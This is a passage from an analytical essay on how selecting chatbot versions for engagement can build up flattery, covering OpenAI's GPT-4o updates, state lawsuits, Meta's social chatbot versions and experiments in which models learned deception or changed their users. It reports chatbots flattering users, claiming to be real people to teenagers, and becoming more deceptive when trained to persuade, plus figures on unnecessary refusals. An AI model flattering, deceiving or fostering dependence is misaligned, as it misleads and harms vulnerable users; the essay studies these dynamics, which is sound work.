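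Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. A useless or mildly harmful gene variant can become common because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome, so the two are usually inherited together. In the Illinois maize, some variants that lowered oil probably became common in the high-oil line this way. Sexual reproduction can separate the two variants over many generations, but launching a model means launching all its traits together.

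Even managers who disliked flattery could have reason to keep GG. If they valued its technical gains at 3 points and counted its extra flattery as a loss of 1 point, GG would beat the older version by 2 points. A third version with the gains and without the flattery would be better than either, but someone would have to train it first.

The example suggests that rapid progress can help unwanted traits persist. When each new model is much more capable than the last, it can have a good deal of unwanted behavior and still be the better choice. If AI progress were slower, a company could go back a version or two without losing much capability. An unwanted trait can persist in this way even if flattery and engagement are uncorrelated, as long as it arrives in the same model as something valuable.

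The flattery may have started even before GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a series of updates in early 2025 increased usage and made ChatGPT behave more like a friend and confidant. During March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out late that month, so some of those conversations probably took place with earlier versions. This is the best evidence in the ChatGPT record that flattery built up over several launches, but it consists of recollections and emails, not scores for each version.

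The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how much of the harm came from flattery, or what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT, but they do explain why OpenAI came to treat the chatbot's personality as a safety problem.

### "Healthy engagement" and the promised fixes

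OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and treats people's return to ChatGPT as a sign that the product is useful. The HH test shows the weakness of this reasoning. More users returned to HH each day, but within a week OpenAI had concluded that HH was worse for them.

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised several changes:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good;
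- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- offer a choice of default personalities;
- announce small updates as well as large ones, along with their known limitations.

The power to block a launch is the most important of these, because it would have stopped HH. It might not have stopped GG if the flattery had built up in steps too small for testers to object to. Preventing that kind of buildup would take a limit on the total change, like the one Bing had for page speed.

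Outsiders had trouble checking whether OpenAI kept these promises. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

An earlier proposal shows how a feature that reduces use can stall before anyone tests it. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers considered having ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed. The idea made no progress for months, until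 reports emerged that some users had been badly affected, and ChatGPT now suggests breaks.

The colleagues' criticism of the study was reasonable, because people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more. But before HH launched, nobody had demanded comparable evidence that it was good for users.

### A colder model and a "Code Orange"

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October to help it recognize people in distress. That month, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found a large improvement in simulated crises,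 except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

These comparisons are good evidence that GPT-5 was safer for people in a crisis. They are weaker evidence about everyday flattery, since a model could handle a suicidal user well and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI also estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. Without the same figure for GPT-4o, we can't tell whether attachment had fallen.

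Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again. Users could soon choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

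A 5% target is modest for an individual user. Someone who opens ChatGPT three days a week would need to open it on one extra day about every seven weeks. Slingshot's eight rounds on Ash raised next-day returns by more than 5%, so a short series of launches could plausibly reach the target. A faster or more accurate chatbot would also attract daily users, so the goal doesn't require flattery. But the message linked the shortfall in users to a model that OpenAI had deliberately made less validating, which gave product teams a reason to make the model warmer.

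OpenAI had promised several default personalities in April, as part of its response to HH's flattery. This timing suggests that reaching the target was not the only reason OpenAI offered a choice of personalities.

Whatever the motive, selectable personalities change how selection works. With a single default, a company has to choose one level of warmth for everybody, and users who dislike flattery limit how much the others get. When users can choose a personality, each group can get what it prefers, so those who most enjoy validation might receive much more of it even if the average stays the same. A company that measured only the average sycophancy of its replies would miss this increase.

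The pressure continued in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red". According to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*, the goals were to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, widen the range of questions it could answer and improve its personalization. Of these, only personalization has much to do with influencing users, given what OpenAI had noticed about memory and sycophancy.

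ChatGPT nevertheless missed a company target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In February 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. People outside the company cannot tell how much of that growth came from changes to the model's personality.

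GPT-4o remained available after it stopped being the default model. A news summary on the page for Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* calls it a "fan-favorite" and reports that OpenAI planned to end outside developers' access to the ChatGPT version of the model on February 16, 2026. That date did not apply to ChatGPT itself. Unwanted traits can also persist because a model with devoted users is harder to withdraw.

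Later in 2026, OpenAI announced two changes in the opposite direction, the cut to teaser-style phrasing in March and the less flattering free version in October.

### What the states allege

If OpenAI's engagement tests did favor flattery, the company's internal records should show it. Lawsuits could make those records public, but so far they have not produced that evidence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to prolong conversations, which bring in training data and paid subscriptions. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but its factual allegations do not mention A/B tests, HH or GG.

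Florida relies instead on how ChatGPT behaves. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites a former OpenAI safety researcher's review of the chat logs of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The Brooks figures describe one extreme case, and the ratio of "yes" to "no" is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. Neither analysis shows why ChatGPT behaved as it did.

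Eight more states sued in October 2026. Arizona's complaint describes ChatGPT as "uniquely sycophantic" and says that its design maximizes the time people spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Idaho's attorney general, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, argues that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT was safe, so they trusted and used it more. By this argument, engagement rose because of what the company told the public, regardless of what its tests selected. Neither report mentions an engagement test. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and will keep adding safeguards.

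The states mainly claim that the design was deliberate, which is more than Paleka's argument about A/B tests requires. The history of HH fits that claim rather badly, because OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a behavior to avoid, its own staff objected to HH, and the company withdrew the model within days. The history fits better with OpenAI accepting a flattering model when the usage figures were good, without having set out to flatter anyone.

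Better evidence may come from an investigation by 42 state attorneys general. In June 2026 they subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged, and they also want details about ChatGPT's sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The most useful records would be the A/B results for all the candidates in the April 2025 test, along with each candidate's conversations with users.

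### Drift, correction or oscillation

If selection for engagement were the main influence on ChatGPT, we would expect each version to be somewhat more flattering than the last. This may have happened in early 2025, when flattery seems to have risen over at least two launches, but it didn't continue. OpenAI withdrew HH in April, replaced GG with a less validating model in August, and reduced flattery further in 2026.

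Some evidence also points to oscillation. GPT-5 was less validating, users complained, and OpenAI then offered warmer personalities as an option, but it did not bring back GPT-4o's manner for everybody. "Correction" therefore seems the better word for the whole sequence, although the push for daily users never went away. This judgment rests on half a dozen changes at one company, and for most of them the evidence is what OpenAI or its employees said about the model. Running the same flattery test on every version could easily change this judgment.

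The correction also doesn't show that the selection pressure was weak. After April 2025, OpenAI began to count flattery against a model, much as chicken breeders began to select against leg problems while still selecting for growth. If OpenAI had then stopped counting flattery against models, the earlier trend might well have resumed.

A new model can also undo what earlier launches built up. GPT-5 was a new default model rather than another revision of GPT-4o, and it seems to have kept little of GPT-4o's manner. In the launch calculation, carry-over may therefore be high between updates of the same model and much lower between one model and its successor. A company that replaces its main model every year or so would then accumulate flattery over only a handful of updates before each replacement, rather than over thirty.

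The comparison between HH and GG is more worrying. HH was so flattering that users made fun of it, and it lasted about four days. GG was less extreme, and it was ChatGPT's default for most of the time from late March until August. The milder version therefore reached people for far longer, at a time when OpenAI already knew it was too sycophantic. Public ridicule can quickly correct obvious flattery, but a series of small launches would tend to produce flattery that people get used to.

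## Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbot

Meta has published figures on how much each version of its social chatbot changed engagement, which OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o updates don't include. The chatbot is part of AI Studio, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the underlying model, V1 to V15. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025, about one a month. Engagement was the stated goal throughout, which makes this the most direct public record of a company selecting for engagement across versions of a chatbot.

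### One cycle

Work on a new version starts from users' conversations with the current one:

1. Meta filters the conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and takes a sample. At least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no single character can supply more than 3%.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the more engaging one. Meta trains reward models on these choices, so that they can score new responses by how engaging an annotator would probably find them.
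3. Developers retrain the chatbot, first on responses that scored well and then by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores.
4. They compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and choose one to release. The comparison covers reward scores, standard benchmarks, safety and a list of habits such as preachiness.
5. A seven-day A/B test compares the new version with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

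Meta needs reward models because it can't train on engagement directly. Engagement is a total of what many people do over a week, and nobody can calculate how a small change in the model's weights would alter it. A reward model can score a single response immediately. It gives each response a number, r, and the probability that an annotator would prefer the first of two responses is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

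If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, it is 73%.

The A/B test measures engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of days that a user engages with the product, so someone who chats on two of the seven days counts as 2/7 and someone who stays away all week counts as zero. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at all that week.

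### Eight A/B tests

The table shows the percentage change in each measure for the eight versions Meta released after the launch, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Release | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.38 (−1.70 to 0.95) | 3.52 (−0.77 to 7.99) |
| V9 | September 2024 | 1.73 (0.71 to 2.76) | 1.38 (−3.03 to 6.00) |
| V10 | September 2024 | 2.09 (0.94 to 3.25) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
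| V11 | October 2024 | 4.47 (3.47 to 5.48) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | November 2024 | 0.05 (−0.40 to 0.48) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | January 2025 | 2.12 (1.56 to 2.68) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | February 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | March 2025 | 0.41 (−0.12 to 0.94) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show that six did. Breadth fell slightly with V8, and depth fell with V12. Both gains are statistically significant for four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14).

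Several of these effects are far larger than those typical at Bing, where a single change rarely moved a metric by more than 0.3%. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, since a new model version combines many changes that a search engine would test separately.

Multiplying the eight results gives a total gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, though this is our own rough estimate, not Meta's. Random error in the tests alone gives a range of about 17% to 25% for breadth and 60% to 90% for depth, and there are other reasons to distrust the totals.

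Multiplying the results only makes sense if each version was tested against the one before it. Nie and colleagues say in one place that the comparison was with previous versions and in another that it was with the "production baseline". These are probably the same, but they may differ after a version fails. If Meta went back to V11 when V12 disappointed, then V13 was tested against V11, the loss from V12 should be left out of the multiplication, and the total for depth becomes 80%. If several versions were tested against the same old model, the true totals could be much smaller.

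New features also contributed. V9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only model, accounting for all of V9's gain. V10 began to send images that users hadn't asked for, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of its improvement. Without V9 and V10, the total gain in breadth is 16%.

Nie and colleagues don't say how many candidates they tested for each version, so it is hard to know how much the winner's curse inflated the results. Novelty may also explain some of the effect in a seven-day test, and they report no holdout that would show how much of the gain lasted.

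Another problem with depth is that it leaves out anyone who didn't engage. Suppose 40 users send 25 messages each in a week and another 10 send 2 each, for an average of 20.4. If a new version drives away the 10 light users and changes nothing else, the average rises by 23% to 25, even though people send fewer messages in total. Losing light users would normally lower breadth, but breadth rose with V11, V13 and V14, so this effect is unlikely to explain the largest gains in depth.

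Meta's chart of total engagement also rises strongly over these months, but Nie and colleagues caution that the model updates don't account for all of the growth. Other product changes can bring people back too. For example, Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a test in AI Studio of characters that message users first, partly to improve "re-engagement and user retention." A feature that reached both groups in an A/B test would raise total engagement without necessarily changing the measured difference between versions.

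Despite these doubts, engagement very probably rose, though unevenly. The gains from V11, V13 and V14 alone compound to a 57% increase in engagement depth, and the other five versions added little. This looks more like a few large improvements with small ones in between than steady accumulation from weak selection.

### The failure of V12

Before an A/B test, Meta calculates a version's *win rate*, which is how often a reward model prefers its response over the previous version's response to the same prompt. V12 won 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, the highest rate in the series, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testing. In the A/B test, breadth stayed the same and depth fell by 2.9%.

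Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. A reward model is reliable for responses like those annotators have compared. If the chatbot is trained hard enough for a high score, it writes responses unlike any of those, and some score well for reasons no annotator would endorse. After V12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

The evidence for that limit is thin. Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed within it, but V14 won 68.1% of the time on users' prompts and then produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had also exceeded 65%, and its results were excellent. The gap between the two kinds of prompt looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. But only one version failed, so almost any rule that singles out V12 will look good.

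Annotators supplied the main training signal for Meta's chatbot, while the A/B test recorded what users did, so the test could reveal that the training had gone wrong. OpenAI's test of HH was not independent of the training signal in this way.

### What users' reactions reward

Annotators are expensive and users give feedback for free, so Meta trained models to predict five things a user might do after a response: continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly matched annotators' preferences between versions.

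Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that none of these signals was fit for direct use in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a chatbot trained to get thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Users also tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-ups will therefore score a long answer higher than a useful question.

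Meta used whether users continued the conversation or gave a thumbs-up to help rank the responses that later versions would train on, though it kept these signals out of direct reinforcement learning. This applies weaker pressure than direct reinforcement learning, but in the same direction. If a flattering response ranks slightly higher, it is slightly more likely to become a training example for the next version.

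Another team at Meta did train directly on one of these reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses would receive a heart, as about one in a thousand did. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and compared them in an A/B test. The one with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its tone was more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

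It also learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to gibberish, because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Paleka expected selection for engagement to favor follow-up questions, but both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many as the one that wasn't. A chatbot's habits can depend a good deal on which user behavior the company counts.

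Han and colleagues also applied the predictor of hearts to ten versions of the chatbot that were not trained to earn hearts. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in A/B tests. The researchers suggest using the predictor to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that, used alone, it would put too much weight on a positive tone.

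That correlation suggests that ordinary versions of Meta's chatbot already differed in ways that changed users' reactions. One predictor could predict most of the difference in advance, so a release filter of this kind would have enough variation to select on. It is less clear that the filter would raise engagement. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but people who already like a chatbot will tend to do both.

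### How habits reached the next version

According to Nie and colleagues, Meta trained each version starting from Llama 3.1, its general-purpose language model, so the changes that training made to V10's weights did not pass directly to V11. This might suggest low carry-over, as between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

V10's habits could still carry over to V11. The prompts for training V11 were real conversations that included V10's earlier replies. For each prompt, one of several models wrote a number of responses, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became a training example if its score passed a threshold. The reward models were trained on annotators' old choices as well as new ones.

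The reward models lost very little of what they had learned from earlier comparisons. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of the September comparisons. Its successor, trained on data up to the end of December, matched 74.2% of the same set. The September model matched only about 57% of choices in later batches. Each batch therefore added new preferences without erasing the old ones, so the standard for a good response built up over time even though changes to the chatbot's weights did not.

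The versions before the launch offer a rough check on whether small gains survived all this retraining. People preferred each version from V3 to V7 over its predecessor only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Meta also compared the versions with GPT-4o, which stands in for the unselected flock that chicken researchers keep. V2 won 38.5% of those comparisons. The formula above converts each win rate into a difference in r. Adding the five small differences to V2's result predicts that V7 would win 44.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. It won 46.2%.

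Steps barely distinguishable from chance therefore added up to a visible improvement, and restarting from a general-purpose model did not erase it. But the paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons. Better starting models may also have helped, since Meta released Llama 3.1 only in late July 2024.

Training on recent conversations made a large difference. In one A/B test, Meta further trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The first copy scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth. Five of the eight released versions had smaller gains in depth than that. Because Meta prefers recent conversations, the version now talking to users has the most influence on its successor.

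The choice of prompts can also change a chatbot's character by accident. Developers often focus training on prompts where a model does badly, which they can identify by low reward scores. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations get lower scores whatever their quality, so choosing the lowest-scoring prompts made role-play and romantic prompts four times too common. They instead chose prompts where the model's responses varied most in quality.

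It can be hard to stop a chatbot from picking up a habit during training. In one test, developers removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that it could not reward them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the chatbot's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in its training conversations and then amplified it. Language models do tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, but copying explains why emojis were present better than it explains why they more than doubled. The reward model still received the words. If it scored excited wording higher, and excited wording usually comes with emojis, then emojis would increase as a correlated response. Rerunning the test with emojis also removed from the conversations would help separate the explanations,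 but Nie and colleagues don't report doing this.

Under either explanation, a company could hide every compliment from its reward model and still end up with a chatbot that gives more compliments. Cleaning the conversations may help. Meta removed overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from both its training examples and its prompts, and repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

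### The traits that changed

Meta also tracked other traits, but few of them through the whole series. This table gives the first and last available figure for each.

| Trait | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with positive sentiment | 47.3% (V1) | 63.0% (V8) |
| Responses with a preachy tone | 26.9% (V3) | 18.6% (V6) |
| Responses that break a character's instructions | 26.6% (V2) | 5.8% (V8) |
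| Responses containing emojis | 27.8% (V1) | 16.7% (V12) |
| Responses containing lists | 3.9% (V2) | 13.2% (V15) |
| Unnecessary refusals, internal prompts | 19.6% (V1) | 14.6% (V15) |
| Unnecessary refusals, users' prompts | 48.8% (V9) | 20.4% (V15) |

These figures come from the detailed table at the end of the paper by Nie and colleagues, which contradicts their text on emojis and refusals. The text describes a spike in emojis around V11 and V12 and an overall change of 238.5%, but the table shows emojis becoming less common. The 238.5% matches the table's increase in lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%. Several other percentages in the text also match the wrong trait, which suggests that somebody mixed up the labels on a chart. In the text, unnecessary refusals of users' requests fall from over 20% to under 5%, but in the table they never fall below 14.9%.

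Positive sentiment is the closest of these traits to warmth, and it rose by almost 16 percentage points. Selection by users can't explain much of the rise. Sentiment had reached 55.6% by V7, before the public launch, when annotators guided development and only three versions had gone through small A/B tests. V8 added another 7.4 points, but its A/B test showed no significant gain in either measure of engagement. The table has no sentiment figures after V8, so we can't tell from it whether the chatbot became warmer during the months when engagement rose most.

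The decline in preachiness may mean that the chatbot lectures users less, which could simply make for better conversation, or that it has stopped objecting to their bad plans. The published scores don't distinguish between the two.

Nie and colleagues argue that the process corrects itself. A bad habit may increase for a version or two, but monitoring reveals it and the next versions reduce it. Some of the figures support this. The share of responses written as an unbroken wall of text rose from 1.3% with V12 to 6.8% with V13, then fell to 0.9% with V14. Unnecessary refusals on internal prompts rose from 17% with V4 to 29% with V5, but didn't return to their earlier level until V10. Emoji use is a poor example because the table doesn't show the spike that Nie and colleagues describe and has no emoji figures after V12 to show a correction.

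Meta did not correct every problem it monitored. The chatbot's score on one coding test fell from 70.0% with V8 to 55.8% with V14, although Meta measured it every time. Its score on another coding test was the same for both versions, so the drop may not reflect a general loss of coding ability. The share of responses containing lists rose from 1.2% with V8 to 13.2% with V14 and V15. Meta had no strong reason to fix either problem, since few people use a social chatbot for code and lists do little harm.

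So developers corrected the problem because they noticed it and cared about it. They would not correct a chatbot habit that users enjoy and nobody measures.

### Training and selection together

The A/B tests may have rejected none of the finished versions, so they may not explain the rise in engagement. Nie and colleagues count all eight versions after the launch as deployed, including V12. If each one did replace its predecessor, the launch decision filtered out no finished versions. Rejecting V12 would have avoided a loss of about 3% in depth, which is small next to the total gain of 74%.

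Developers did select among checkpoints before each release, but they haven't published how many there were or how the rejected ones scored. They also used A/B tests to choose between training methods. For example, a chatbot trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had 1.5% more breadth than one trained with the method Meta had been using, so Meta switched. A training method can affect every later version even when the model starts afresh, so its carry-over could be close to 1, as with website code.

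Training probably contributed most. It rewarded responses that annotators found engaging, thousands of times, before users saw any of them. That contribution belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, and it can't be separated from selection using the published record. The 21% and 74% figures are good evidence that engagement can accumulate when a company pursues it from version to version, but much weaker evidence of how much launch decisions can do alone.

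### What Meta did not publish

Nie and colleagues describe AI Studio as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they publish no measure of flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence or users' long-term well-being for any of the 15 versions. The record therefore can't show whether user-influencing behavior increased along with engagement. People may have sent more messages because the characters stayed in role and refused fewer requests, because they liked the pictures, or because they had become attached.

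Common Sense Media (2025) tested Meta's AI companions in the summer after V15 and found that they regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. This is worrying, and it fits the definition of user-influencing behavior, since a chatbot that claims to be a person might keep someone talking by deception. But the tests did not compare successive versions, so they don't show whether selection made such claims more common.

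Researchers can measure chatbot users' well-being, at least in a single survey. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a competing product. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use was associated with lower well-being, though unhappy people may use chatbots more. Meta was better placed to separate cause from effect because it was already assigning users to different versions at random. Asking both groups about loneliness would have been a much stronger test, though seven days may be too short for an effect to appear.

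Slingshot has published more about its users. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how users of Ash would behave after each response, including whether they would agree with the chatbot, gain an insight, express distress or return another day. They then simulated conversations in which Ash chose the best of four possible responses at each turn, under different definitions of "best".

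Choosing whatever made users most likely to agree raised predicted retention 95% as much as the mixture of 26 signals that Slingshot later used for its live version, so a company that looked only at retention would have had little reason to prefer the mixture. Choosing directly for predicted returns raised it only about half as much as the mixture did. But users who agreed more also wrote shorter messages and reported fewer insights. They showed fewer signs of distress too, which the researchers attributed to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

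The exact figure of 95% deserves caution because a second model estimated retention from conversations with simulated users. The researchers trust that model to rank the options but not to measure the size of the differences between them. Users also agree with good advice, so their agreement doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot flattered them.

Slingshot then trained Ash on the mixture and tested the result for three weeks with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6. In the conversations, users expressed more positive feelings, more insight and more appreciation, and more often took steps to change their behavior. They also agreed with Ash more often, which could mean they trusted Ash more for good reasons, or that Ash had learned to say things that are easy to agree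 with.

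## Experiments on whether selection for engagement favors influencing users

The records from OpenAI, Meta and Slingshot don't show whether the more engaging candidates also tend to influence users more, because those candidates differed in many ways at once. Experimenters can change one behavior and keep the rest the same, and they have found that some kinds of flattery and emotional pressure keep people chatting longer or make them say they would use a chatbot again. But these experiments didn't measure whether people came back on a later day.

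### Copying the most successful learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the experiment most like a series of launches, though it involved no chatbots or people. The paper starts from a program that predicts what users will click. The program can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The designers want it only to predict better.

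If training rewards each prediction separately, it doesn't reward a program for changing its users, because the benefit comes only in later predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner's training corresponds to a chatbot's training, and the copying corresponds to launch decisions.

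In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's score by a full point, so always defecting averages −0.5 points per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Cooperating represents the unwanted behavior, such as giving up some accuracy now to make users more predictable later. Training gave each learner credit only for the current step, so it should have learned to defect, and without the outer loop it almost always did.

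With the outer loop, learners in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though nobody had changed the points or made the training more far-sighted. Some learners happened to cooperate more, scored better by the end of the interval and were copied. This was more likely when copying was more frequent and when populations were larger, since larger populations contain more outliers.

Learners cooperated even when the outer loop copied them after every step, before any later benefit could show. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current score already includes the reward for its past behavior. An A/B test mostly prevents this because it assigns users at random, so every candidate starts with people who have the same history. But a candidate can still change its users during the test and benefit before the test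 ends.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users became more loyal to the site if the top article interested them. Twenty recommendation programs learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the outer loop copied the most accurate ones. This copying made the programs accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until a single type dominated. Better prediction does not fully explain the extra change, because among programs with the same accuracy, those in the outer loop changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

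These simulated users were a few equations, and the researchers deliberately made them changeable. The outer loop also selected for accuracy, not engagement. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how strong the effect would be in a real product, but it shows that selection can bring out behavior that training does not reward.

Chatbot training is often short-sighted in the same way. Meta's reward models score one response at a time, and the score doesn't depend on whether the user comes back tomorrow. A seven-day A/B test does measure whether users come back, so a launch decision could favor a candidate model that makes people dependent, even if no reward signal in training favored dependence. However, the effect was strongest in populations of hundreds of learners with frequent copying, whereas a company may compare three candidates a month.

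The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice then leaves the benefit to the next learner there. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the simulated news site, it made no clear difference to how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to that setting because the copies of the site grow different over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

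A chatbot company could do something similar by moving users to a different candidate model after each conversation and scoring each candidate only on its own conversations. If one candidate made people dependent, that would then raise its rivals' scores as much as its own. But the company would no longer learn which candidate brings people back, which is often the reason for the test.

### Training on what an audience prefers

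More recent experiments use language models, which can influence people in many more ways than a program that ranks articles. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

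The table shows the results of the second version on new items. The third column shows how often the trained model beat the original, where 50% would be a tie. The last two columns show how many messages GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
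| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behavior more in social media posts.

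The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The sales figures reflect simulated customers' preferences between pitches, not actual purchases.

Deception can't explain most of the success either. In the Llama sales test, training added about 0.3 deceptive pitches per hundred. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points gained. Something else made the pitches more persuasive, and deception rose alongside it, as a correlated response would. Milder exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't flag may have contributed more. If the flagged pitches are the main concern, a seller could discard them and keep nearly all of the gain.

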